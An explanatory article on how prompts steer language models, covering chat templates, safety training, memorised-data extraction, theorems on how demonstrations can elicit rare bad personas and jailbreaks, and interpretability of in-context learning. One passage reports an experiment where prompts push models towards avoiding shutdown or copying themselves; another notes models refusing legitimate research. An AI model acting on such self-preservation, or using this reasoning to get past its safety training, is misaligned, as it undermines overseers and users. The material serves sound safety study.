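# Prompting as a way to control language models, and what it does to safety training and memorised data

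## What a prompt is and how it controls a model

A prompt is the text a language model receives before it generates a response. It can be one question typed into a chat window or hundreds of pages of instructions, documents and earlier conversation. Most users cannot change the model itself, so nearly all their control over it comes from the prompt.

The meaning of "prompt" has widened. In an example of translating "llama" into French, the 2020 paper on GPT-3, an OpenAI model, used "prompt" only for the word "llama" and called the request to translate it the "task description". *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey that draws on 1,565 papers, uses "prompt" for the entire string that goes into the model, which is now the usual meaning.

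### From text to probabilities

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the typical vocabulary size as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. For any sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. In Barolo's example, a model given "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. A program picks one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a special stop token or the text reaches a length limit. A model's context window is the most text it can process at once.

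Each pick depends on everything before it, so the probability of a whole continuation is a product. For a prompt *p* and a continuation *y* of ℓ tokens, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, write it in essentially this form:

$$q(y \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(y_t \mid p, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already generated. The prompt appears in every factor, so it influences every token in the reply.

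Suppose a toy model can choose from only four words to follow "The film was", and someone then adds one sentence before that phrase.

| Next word | "The film was" | "Half the audience left early. The film was" |
|---|---|---|
| great | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| good | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| dull | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| terrible | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The added sentence makes "terrible" ten times as likely, although it contains no instruction and no opinion of the film. Nothing inside the model has changed. If a full stop follows "terrible" with probability 0.6 in both cases, the probability of the complete ending rises from 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 to 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.30.

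The output also depends on the rule for picking a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the toy model writes "great" without the added sentence and "terrible" with it. Top-*k* sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities and draws from those. With *k* = 2 and no added sentence, only "great" (0.625) and "good" (0.375) remain, so "terrible" cannot appear. Temperature sampling sharpens or flattens the whole distribution. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "terrible" drops from 5% to about 0.7%. The same model and prompt may therefore regularly produce an output under one setting that they never produce under another.

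### Changing the prompt and changing the weights

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that turn input tokens into probabilities. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) distinguishes interventions during training, which change the weights, from interventions during use, which change the context in which the model runs.

A developer could have made the toy model gloomy by fine-tuning it, that is, by training it further on a pile of hostile reviews. It would then lean towards "terrible" for every user, until someone trained it again. The added sentence works only while it stays in the prompt. It costs almost nothing, though, and anyone who can type into the model can try it. (Activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal states while it runs, leaves both the prompt and the weights alone, but it needs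 access to those internal states.)

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour that comes from the prompt while the weights stay fixed. Schulhoff and colleagues warn that "learn" is misleading here, since the prompt may only specify a task that the training data already contained. The GPT-3 paper deliberately left open whether a model learns new tasks from its prompt or recognises tasks from its training. This matters for safety because if prompts mostly select among behaviours already in the weights, they may still be able to select one that later training discouraged but did not remove.

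### The forms a prompt takes

The simplest form of prompt is an instruction. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to its Claude models, recommends giving the reason along with the rule. For example, just telling the model not to use ellipses works less well than explaining that a speech engine will read the reply aloud and cannot pronounce them.

Demonstrations are examples of an input and its response. Schulhoff and colleagues give the example of "Night: Noche" followed by "Morning:", which calls for a Spanish translation without an explicit instruction. The GPT-3 paper called a prompt with no examples "zero-shot" and one with several, typically 10 to 100, "few-shot". Anthropic counts examples among the most reliable ways to set format and tone, but advises varying them because a model can pick up unintended patterns.

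A system prompt contains standing instructions that an operator (the company or developer deploying the model) places before the conversation. It often includes a persona, such as a coding assistant who specialises in Python. According to Anthropic, even a one-sentence persona makes a difference.

A caller can also write the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue from there. In the product above, this fixes the first few tokens of *y*, and every later token then depends on them. In 2024 Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* recommended the technique for "increased steerability". From its Claude 4.6 models onwards, Anthropic no longer accepts a reply begun this way at the end of a conversation. It says newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses unnecessary. The former uses it lists include getting round needless refusals.

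Some text in a prompt comes from neither the operator nor the user. A program may search a database or the web and paste in what it finds, or run a tool the model requested and add the result. This text joins the same sequence as the instructions and also affects the probabilities of whatever follows.

A language model converts every token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A soft prompt is a sequence of such vectors that an optimisation procedure has learned while the model's weights stayed frozen. The possible sequences include the equivalent of every prompt in words, but most of them correspond to no words, so soft prompts can do everything that ordinary prompts can and possibly a good deal more. Using one requires feeding vectors directly into the model, which a chat window does not allow.

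### How a chat template joins the parts

A chat product displays messages from separate speakers, but the model receives one sequence of tokens. A chat template is a rule for converting the list of messages into that sequence, according to *Chat templates*, documentation from Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models. The template inserts special tokens that mark where each message begins and which speaker it belongs to. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes special tokens as reserved vocabulary entries that carry structure instead of linguistic content.

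In one of Hugging Face's examples, the system message asks for replies in the style of a pirate and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template writes a marker for the system role, the pirate instruction and an end marker, then does the same for the user's question. It then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues in pirate talk. Without that last marker, a model may carry on writing the user's message instead of answering it. The markers are conventions that differ even between two chat models built from the same base, Mistral-7B. Hugging Face warns that using the wrong markers makes performance drastically worse.

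Tools make the prompt longer. For its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI (2025) documents a format with five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. In one example, a system message sets the date and the amount of reasoning. A developer message then specifies a friendly tone and lists some weather functions, and the user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model reasons, calls a function and receives the result, which is that the sun is out. All of this is the prompt for what the model generates next. If instructions conflict, the system message ranks highest, followed by the developer, the user, the assistant and the tool.

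That ranking depends on training. The template labels each stretch of text, but a low-ranking message can still affect the output because every token can influence the ones after it. Similarly, OpenAI says that writing a required output format into the prompt influences the model but does not guarantee that it complies. A developer who needs a guaranteed format has to restrict which tokens the sampling program may pick.

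### What training leaves in the weights

Training on raw text produces a base model, which continues an instruction as it would any other text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue next-token training on pairs of instructions and good responses. OpenAI's early InstructGPT used about 13,000 such pairs written by people, and Barolo notes that newer systems often use millions. Preference training usually follows. People rank several responses to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards responses that score well. Both stages change the language model's weights, and therefore the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens after any given prompt.

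Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse or avoid harmful outputs. It makes refusal the likely continuation of certain requests, but a refusal is still generated text, so its probability depends on the prompt. Products often add separate filters outside the model. Models sometimes answer requests they should refuse and refuse requests they should answer, and Barolo mentions models that turn down legitimate research on sensitive subjects. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. Fine-tuning can also undo safety training. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a limited number of well-chosen training examples can significantly undermine it. That result concerns changes to the weights and doesn't establish how much a prompt can do.

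A model has memorised a passage from its training data if it gives the passage a higher probability than general predictability explains. Models memorise only some of their training data. Almost any model of English can finish a proverb or a stock phrase, so a correct ending alone is little evidence of memorisation, and researchers also need to compare the result with text the model never saw.

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce memorised text by prompting it, and it matters mainly for privacy and copyright. The usual test prompts the model with the opening of a training passage (the prefix) and checks whether it continues with the text that comes next (the suffix). *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) goes further and measures the probability that the model generates the exact suffix. This is the product of the probabilities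 of each token, so it can be low even when every token is likely. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, it generates a 50-token suffix exactly about 60% of the time; at 0.9 per token, the figure is about 0.5%. A passage can therefore be clearly encoded in the weights and still almost never be generated, and Cooper and colleagues stress that some memorised text may not be reliably extractable with any prompt. They also exclude cases where the prompt contains the passage and asks the model to repeat it, since copying is not evidence of memorisation.

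### Authorised and unauthorised steerability

Steerability is how far and how precisely an intervention, here a prompt, can move a model's outputs towards a chosen target. Hoscilowicz distinguishes authorised steerability, the ability of builders and users to get the behaviour they intend, from unauthorised steerability, the ability of attackers to get behaviour the model should not produce. Safety requires high authorised steerability, so that an instruction to stop or refuse takes effect, while security requires as little unauthorised steerability as possible.

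His own experiment shows why the two are hard to separate. He gave Qwen3 models 76 scenarios that invite behaviour such as avoiding shutdown or copying oneself, and ended each prompt with one of two short additions. One encouraged the model to preserve its ability to act, and the other demanded openness and compliance with human overrides. For the 30-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, another model judged that 82% of responses showed the unwanted behaviour with the encouraging text and 3% with the restraining text. For the base model of the same size, the figures were 60% and 25%, so the choice of text made less difference. The test is small, and no prompt contained both additions, so it does not show whose text the model would follow if an operator and an attacker were both writing to it.

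Providers already face this tension in their products. Developers who build on Claude have good reasons to rewrite earlier parts of a conversation, for instance to shorten it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the same freedom helps people who copy Claude's abilities into other models without permission, so the company now restricts such edits on its newest models when the model's earlier reasoning stays in the conversation. Legitimate developers may have to adapt their software as a result. A provider can impose a rule like this only because it keeps the weights on its own machines. Hoscilowicz points out that once the weights are public, an attacker can fine-tune the model as well as prompt it.

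A model that follows its operator's prompts more closely may also be easier for an attacker to steer towards forbidden outputs, because both write into the same sequence. But following instructions well includes following an instruction to refuse, and post-training could teach a model to give more weight to some roles than to others. An attacker seeking stored text may not gain in the same way, because a prompt can only bring out what the weights already hold, and closer control over tone or format need not make the model more likely to reproduce an exact passage.

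## What mathematics says about the reach of prompts

Some researchers have proved that a suitable prompt can make a transformer compute anything a computer can compute, while others have proved that prompts cannot give a model certain very simple skills. These results seem to conflict mostly because the proofs cover different models, and because some consider prompts made of words while others consider prompts made of freely chosen vectors.

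### Prompts as control inputs

Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system, such as an aircraft on autopilot, by choosing its inputs. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) apply it to language models. The system's state is the whole token sequence so far. At each step, the controller may add a token of its choice, which is the control input, and if it doesn't, the model adds the next token. They assume greedy decoding, so the same prompt always gives the same output.

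The controller chooses a prompt *u*, which goes before a starting text $x_0$ that the controller cannot change. An output *y* is reachable from $x_0$ if some prompt makes the model write *y* directly after $x_0$. The controller may not type the output itself. The reachable output set contains every reachable *y*. In the toy model described earlier, "terrible" is reachable from "The film was" because a prompt sentence about the audience leaving early makes "terrible" the most probable next word.

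A fully controllable model could reach every output from every starting text. There are far too many sequences to check this, so Bhargava and colleagues define a statistical version. For pairs of starting texts and target outputs drawn from a data set, a model is *k*-ε controllable if

$$\Pr\left[\,y \notin R^k(x_0)\,\right] \le \varepsilon$$

where $R^k(x_0)$ is the set of outputs reachable with prompts of at most *k* tokens. If prompts of up to ten tokens reach 97% of the targets, the model is *k*-ε controllable on that data set with *k* = 10 and ε = 0.03.

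Short prompts cannot fully control a model's output. Under greedy decoding, each prompt gives one output, so there cannot be more reachable outputs than prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰ prompts of ten tokens and 50,000²⁰ possible outputs of twenty, so nearly all of those outputs are unreachable with a ten-token prompt.

Their main theorem concerns self-attention, the part of a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) that moves information between tokens. For each position in the text, an attention head scores the tokens it can see and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. Its output is the weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens. Prompt tokens pull this average one way and the starting text pulls it another. Bhargava and colleagues prove that a target output is unreachable if, at any position *i*,

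$$\lVert Y^{\,i}_{\perp} \rVert > k\,\gamma_i$$

The left side is the size of the part of the head's output, for the starting text alone, that is perpendicular to the target. The prompt would have to cancel this part. On the right, *k* is the number of prompt tokens and $\gamma_i$ limits how much each can contribute to the cancelling. This limit depends on the head's weights, the starting text and the largest vector allowed in the prompt. Doubling the length of the prompt doubles the threshold.

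This theorem identifies some outputs that a head cannot produce, but it does not establish that the others are reachable. It also covers only one attention layer, whereas a language model stacks many, with other components in between. And $\gamma_i$ grows exponentially with the largest possible attention score, so the threshold may be too high to exclude much. *When control meets large language models* (2026) still describes theorems as bounding the reachable set from above and successful searches for prompts as bounding it from below.

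Bhargava and colleagues tested three models of the time, Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, on starting texts of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia. They used optimisation programs to search for prompts of at most ten tokens that would make a chosen token the most likely next one. When the target was the article's actual next token, they succeeded in at least 97% of 5,000 cases. For targets among the 75 tokens that a model already ranked most likely, they succeeded at least 85% of the time. When they drew targets evenly from Falcon-7b's whole ranking, they succeeded only 46% of the time. Even so, prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

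These percentages are lower bounds, since a search can miss a prompt that works. But the targets were single tokens, and steering one token is much easier than steering a paragraph. An optimised prompt also may not resemble anything a person would write, so later researchers have estimated controllability by sampling ordinary prompts instead.

### Demonstrations as evidence

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, offer a reason why a few lines of text can change so much. To predict the next word of a document, it helps to work out what sort of document it is. A short biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. They call this hidden pattern a latent concept. An ideal predictor considers every concept and weights it by how well it fits the prompt:

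$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{concept}} p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})$$

In one example, the prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. Both demonstrations pair a name with a nationality, so that pattern gains weight relative to other possible patterns. With enough demonstrations, it accounts for nearly all of the prediction.

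The proof by Xie and colleagues needs strong assumptions. The training documents must come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple text generators that move between unseen states. The language model must have learned that mixture perfectly, and the mixture must already include the concept behind the prompt. Prompts also differ from the training documents, since real biographies do not jump from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi's name. The proof shows that the model still infers the right concept if that concept differs from every other by more than the error this mismatch introduces.

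They also built a small artificial data set with this structure. Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, both learned in context after training on it, and did better with more and longer examples. The latent concepts in the data were crucial to this learning. Larger models learned better in context even when they predicted the training data no better, which did not follow from the theory. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from toy settings to large models.

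Suppose a model could continue as either a helpful assistant or an unwanted persona, with prior odds of 1 to 1,000 for the unwanted persona. If the unwanted persona is twice as likely as the assistant to produce each demonstration in the prompt, then each demonstration doubles those odds.

| Demonstrations | Odds for the unwanted persona | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 to 1,000 | 3.1% |
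| 10 | 1,024 to 1,000 | 50.6% |
| 15 | 32,768 to 1,000 | 97.0% |
| 20 | about 1,049 to 1 | 99.9% |

Someone who stopped testing at five demonstrations might conclude that the persona hardly matters. If safety training cut the persona's prior odds from one in a thousand to one in a million, it would take twenty demonstrations instead of ten to make the odds about even. An attacker would therefore need only ten more demonstrations to offset a thousandfold improvement in ordinary behaviour.

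That conclusion depends heavily on the factor of two. If each demonstration multiplied the odds by only 1.1, it would take 73 demonstrations to make the odds even. If demonstrations were equally likely under both personas, no number would be enough. An example of the assistant declining would lower the odds. Only experiments with many demonstrations can show how strongly real models respond.

### Why a rare behaviour can be prompted

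Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, develop this reasoning into a theorem about safety. Their framework, behaviour expectation bounds, gives every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. A model's behaviour after a given prompt is the average score of the next sentence it would write. They then write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well behaved part:

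$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

The theorem makes an assumption about each of three quantities:

- α, the weight of the bad part before any prompt, must be above zero, however small.
- γ is a negative score, and the bad part must score γ or worse on average whatever the prompt.
- β measures how easy the two parts are to tell apart. On average, each sentence drawn from the bad part must shift the log-odds towards it by more than β.

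In the persona example, β is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. Under these assumptions, Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, for any positive ε, using at most about this many sentences:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

Each bad sentence multiplies the odds, so enough of them will overcome any starting weight above zero. The prompt length needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so making a behaviour much rarer lengthens the prompt only a little. With β at 0.69 and ε at 0.1, 16 sentences are guaranteed to be enough when α is one in 1,000, and 26 when it is one in a million.

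Wolf and colleagues also examine some common defences. If an operator puts a fixed block of well-behaved text first, the length needed for the attack grows in proportion to the length of that block. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies become evidence for the good part, so a user needs more text than in a single prompt. If the operator generates *n* replies and keeps the best one, the attack needs an extra length of log *n* divided by β, which is about seven more sentences for 100 replies in the example above. Each defence makes the attack longer, but none rules it out. A strict limit on prompt length could rule it out, and they note that such a limit might serve as a guardrail.

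The researchers tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, a model from 2023. Nobody can extract the "bad part" of a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to show a particular trait and prompted the original with sentences the copy wrote. For agreeableness, they estimated that about three sentences would change the original model's behaviour, and it changed at a similar length. Putting an aligning prompt first delayed the change by about one sentence. In the version of the model without safety training, β was about five times smaller. They conjecture that preference training may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to trigger with a prompt.

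The theorem assumes that the model has a bad part that stays bad even after a prompt telling it to stop, and that β does not fade as the prompt gets longer. If β does fade, the required length may no longer depend on the logarithm of 1/α. These assumptions are stronger than people often suggest when they summarise the theorem as meaning that any behaviour with a non-zero probability can be prompted. For example, a model might write a rude sentence once in a thousand, at random, whatever came before. Putting ten rude sentences in the prompt would make no difference, because this model has no persistently rude part for the prompt to select.

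Chat templates raise another problem because the mixture has to describe the whole sequence, including the user's words. Polite assistants also meet rude users, so a rude message need not be evidence that a rude reply comes next. If the good and bad parts assign the message the same probability, it does not change the odds between them. Post-training could in principle train a model to treat user text this way. The Llama 2 result suggests that this model had not learned to do so reliably, at least for the mild traits in the test.

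The guarantee also covers only the next sentence, not a long harmful answer. But the prompt lengths are upper bounds, so an attacker may find a shorter prompt that works.

### What a prompt cannot change

If prompts work by selecting among patterns a model already has, there should be things it cannot learn from them. Petrov, Torr and Bibi, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023), derive such a limit from the way attention works. They study prefix-tuning, which places learned vectors in front of the text at every layer, whereas a soft prompt places them only at the first. Prefixes can therefore do anything that soft prompts or words can, so a limit on prefixes also applies to ordinary prompts placed before the text.

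Let $A_{ij}$ be the attention that position *i* gives to position *j* without a prefix. If one prefix vector takes a share $A'_{i0}$ of the attention, the rest becomes

$$A'_{ij} = A_{ij}\,(1 - A'_{i0})$$

A prefix reduces the attention on everything after it by the same factor, so if "tomato" attends most to "salad", no prefix in that layer can make it attend more to something else in the text. The head's output becomes a mixture of its original output and a vector that does not depend on the text, so the prefix can only push it in a fixed direction. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can change the attention scores.

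Petrov and colleagues tested this on very small transformers. They trained one to sort numbers in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while prefix-tuning scored 0%. They trained another model on four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one and adding two. Without a prefix, it performed one of them at random, but a suitable prefix made it perform the chosen task at least 90% of the time.

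Prefixes could also combine skills. A larger model trained on the same four tasks had never sorted a list and then added one to each number, but with a prefix it did so with 93% accuracy. A prefix achieved only 1% accuracy when the task was to replace each number with how often it appeared in the list. In a further test of that task, a small change to the weights reached 92%, while a prefix with the same number of adjustable values scored 0%.

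Petrov and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks expose skills that safety training has hidden but not removed. This fits the Bayesian picture, but their own experiments also show that a prompt can combine existing abilities into a new one. A harmful answer therefore need not depend on any single harmful skill that a developer could find and delete.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives a Bayesian example of the same limit. A model learns to predict tosses of coins whose biases are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Suppose it must then predict coins with only two possible biases. A sequence of tosses in the prompt can make it predict as though the coin had one particular bias, but no sequence can make it predict as though only those two were possible. Soft prompts improved the predictions without making them optimal, and changing the weights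 allowed more flexibility. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) likewise constructs a simple data set that a fixed one-layer transformer cannot reproduce with any soft prompt.

It is less clear how far these limits extend to large models. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that a prefix can alter attention in later layers by changing what those layers receive. Their proof does not cover prompts placed after the text, and they test mostly on toy tasks. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes their explanation more directly. It reports that prefixes in language models change attention patterns significantly, especially when they are long, but still perform badly. This need not contradict the proof, which shows only that a prefix cannot change relative attention within one layer. But it suggests that something else may limit prefixes in real models.

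### Proofs that a suitable prompt exists

Other researchers have proved almost the opposite. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2025) proves that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that a single finite transformer can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that a prefix on a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function.

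The same three people proved both the limits and the universal result, and the two are compatible. The universal proofs use weights chosen for the purpose. In the Turing-complete case, the transformer acts as a general-purpose computer and the prompt is its program. The 2023 paper also contains a construction in which one learned vector stores a table of answers and the model looks them up, which requires no new attention pattern. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) also uses transformers designed for the proof, and one version needs an unusual activation function. None of these results shows that ordinary training produces suitable weights.

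Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, avoid that problem by leaving out training. They prove that, with probability one, a one-layer transformer with random weights can be made to approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions by giving it a soft prompt. The prompt stores a set of sample points with the function's value at each. Attention gives the most weight to points close to the query and averages their values, and more points give a better approximation. All the information about the function is in the prompt, so a proof of this kind doesn't show what a model learned in training or what safety training removed.

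Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, show that a typical modern transformer can produce every possible output vector. Their result comes closer to real models because it holds for all but a vanishingly small set of possible weights. Each block of the transformer adds a correction to its input, computed from a normalised copy of that input. Normalising limits the size of the copy and hence the size of the correction. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that, for any target vector, some input plus its correction equals the target exactly. A stack of such blocks can therefore also produce any target. Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that, in theory, safety training cannot stop these architectures from producing harmful outputs.

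To exploit this, an attacker would need to feed the model arbitrary vectors. Jiang and Haghtalab state that their theorems do not directly apply to prompts made of tokens, and do not guarantee that anyone could find the required input with a realistic amount of computing. They got GPT-2 to produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article, which the 2019 model could not have seen in training. A tester who controls the input vectors can therefore get a model to output text it never memorised, which matters for any claim that training data has been extracted.

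### Prompts made of words

Most of the existence proofs rely on prompts made of vectors. In December 2025, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* still described prompting for discrete functions as unexplored. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers only prompts made of tokens, given to a model with fixed weights. It measures success by the probability the model gives to the correct answers.

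They prove that deciding whether a good enough prompt exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer, so no known method solves every case efficiently. However, the proof encodes a logic puzzle in a specially built transformer, so it concerns the hardest cases. The searches on Falcon and Llama often found a successful prompt of ten tokens or fewer. Developers therefore cannot rely on this result to keep attackers from finding a jailbreak.

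Yu and colleagues also prove that word prompts lack the universality of soft prompts. For some sets of questions, no transformer can give every possible set of answers with high probability, whatever prompt of reasonable length it receives. As the prompt grows, the model's responses to two different questions can become too similar to separate. (By "reasonable" they mean that the length of the prompt is at most polynomial in the length of the answers.)

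A very short prompt barely changes the average probability of the tokens in a much longer answer, because the model's attention spreads over more and more text as the answer grows. This is consistent with the claim that a few sentences can switch a model's persona. The calculation measures how well the model predicts each token when it can already see the correct answer up to that point. When the model writes its own answer, a short prompt can still determine how the answer begins, and the beginning then influences the rest.

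If a prompt is long enough, the question instead has little influence on the answer, and two questions of equal length that end in the same token get almost the same answer. For some models and tasks, keeping the prompt's length in proportion to the answer's avoids both problems. The proofs do not establish how long is too long for any particular commercial model. People regularly ask short questions about long documents and get relevant answers, so current models must often operate well below that length.

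When a developer tunes a prompt on a set of test questions, good performance carries over to new questions if the test questions far outnumber the tokens in the prompt. Otherwise the prompt may have room to encode the test answers, and its score could be misleading.

Yu and colleagues prove a stronger form of the earlier counting argument. For any model and question, some long answers remain improbable under every much shorter prompt, because there are more answers than prompts. A short prefix from a book is too short to specify the pages that follow, so if a model continues it word for word at length, the information must come mostly from the weights or from the predictability of the text itself.

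## What studies of model internals show about prompts and refusals

The Bayesian account predicts how demonstrations change a model's output, but it does not identify which parts of the network produce the change. Researchers who have the model's weights can look for those parts by recording the model's internal computations as it processes a prompt, then changing one of them and checking whether the output changes too. They need the second step because many internal quantities correlate with any given behaviour without causing it.

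A transformer keeps a vector for every token in the text, called the token's hidden state. Each layer adds to this vector, using attention heads to bring in information from earlier tokens and an MLP to process it. After the last layer, the hidden state of the last token determines the probabilities for the next token. Earlier parts of the prompt can therefore affect the next token only through attention heads.

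### Finding an earlier match and copying what followed

The simplest way to use a prompt is to look for a repetition. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied attention heads that do this. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and now reaches "Mrs" again:

1. In an early layer, one head copies information about each token into the hidden state of the token after it. The state at "Dursley" now records that "Mrs" came before.
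2. In a later layer, a second head, the induction head, starts from the new "Mrs" and searches for a state that records "Mrs" as the previous token. It finds "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" forward, which makes it more likely as the next token.

Induction heads can repeat any pair of tokens from earlier in the text, including random ones. They can also cause wrong predictions. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, models became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" once they had induction heads, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

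Some of these heads also make looser matches. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found one that linked words to their translations in English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is a fruit or an animal. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same two categories.

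Researchers measured in-context learning by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text and the 50th. Early in training, the advantage at the later token jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, which means that the model gives the correct token roughly 1.5 times the probability at the 500th position that it does at the 50th. Induction heads appeared in the same short period. One-layer models, which cannot chain two heads together, never improved much. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the matching that induction heads do, one-layer models improved as well.

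They also removed heads from small trained models. In models built only from attention layers, nearly all the in-context learning came from induction heads. They did not run this test on their largest models, where the evidence is mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the test to somewhat larger models, using artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without its induction heads, but still better than chance.

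### A task stored in one vector

A model can give the opposite of a word even when that opposite appears nowhere in the prompt, which copying cannot explain. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for a hidden representation of the task itself. They gave models prompts with several worked examples, such as words and their opposites, and recorded each attention head's average output at the last token. Then they shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed a consistent task. While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

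A few heads had most of the effect. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues selected 10 of its 448 attention heads. For each task, they summed the average outputs of these heads to get a function vector, then added it to the hidden state of a prompt with no examples. Across six tasks, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. They counted only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples, so these figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores.

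The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed a sentence about what a word usually means, it gave an antonym 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that the vector triggers further computation rather than containing the answer.

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) reports a similar result using a different method. Its prompts ended with an arrow after the question, as in "Corn →". The researchers copied the hidden state at the arrow in a prompt with examples over the one in a prompt without examples. Across 18 tasks, this preserved about 80–90% of the models' accuracy with examples. Without examples or the copied state, the models reached only 10–20% of that accuracy.

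In their most telling test, the researchers gave the model a prompt with examples of one task and inserted the state from another. When the examples picked the last item of a list and the state was for picking the first, the model picked the first 78% of the time. When the examples showed the past tense and the state was for "-ing" forms, it wrote the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The inserted state mostly determined the output, even though the examples were still in the prompt.

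All 18 tasks were simple and had one-token answers. Hendel and colleagues do not explain how the model builds the vector, and *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) still describes the process as poorly understood. It conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations.

### Which heads matter depends on the test

Induction heads and the heads behind function vectors are two proposed explanations of in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two groups barely overlap, but heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other. Removing induction heads can therefore also remove some of the function-vector mechanism.

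Yin and Steinhardt separated the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads by removing each kind while sparing the strongest heads of the other. In models above a billion parameters, removing only induction heads hurt accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt about as little as removing random heads did, while removing only function-vector heads hurt it badly. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

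When they switched to Olsson and colleagues' measure, which is the difference in loss between late and early tokens, they found that induction heads mattered more in models above 345 million parameters. Both groups called what they measured "in-context learning". Artificial sequences with repeating patterns are also likely to favour induction heads, so the 2025 result on such sequences need not conflict with this one. A claim that a component drives in-context learning is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the task and model size.

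Induction heads and function-vector heads may still have a common origin. In the models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had started as induction heads.

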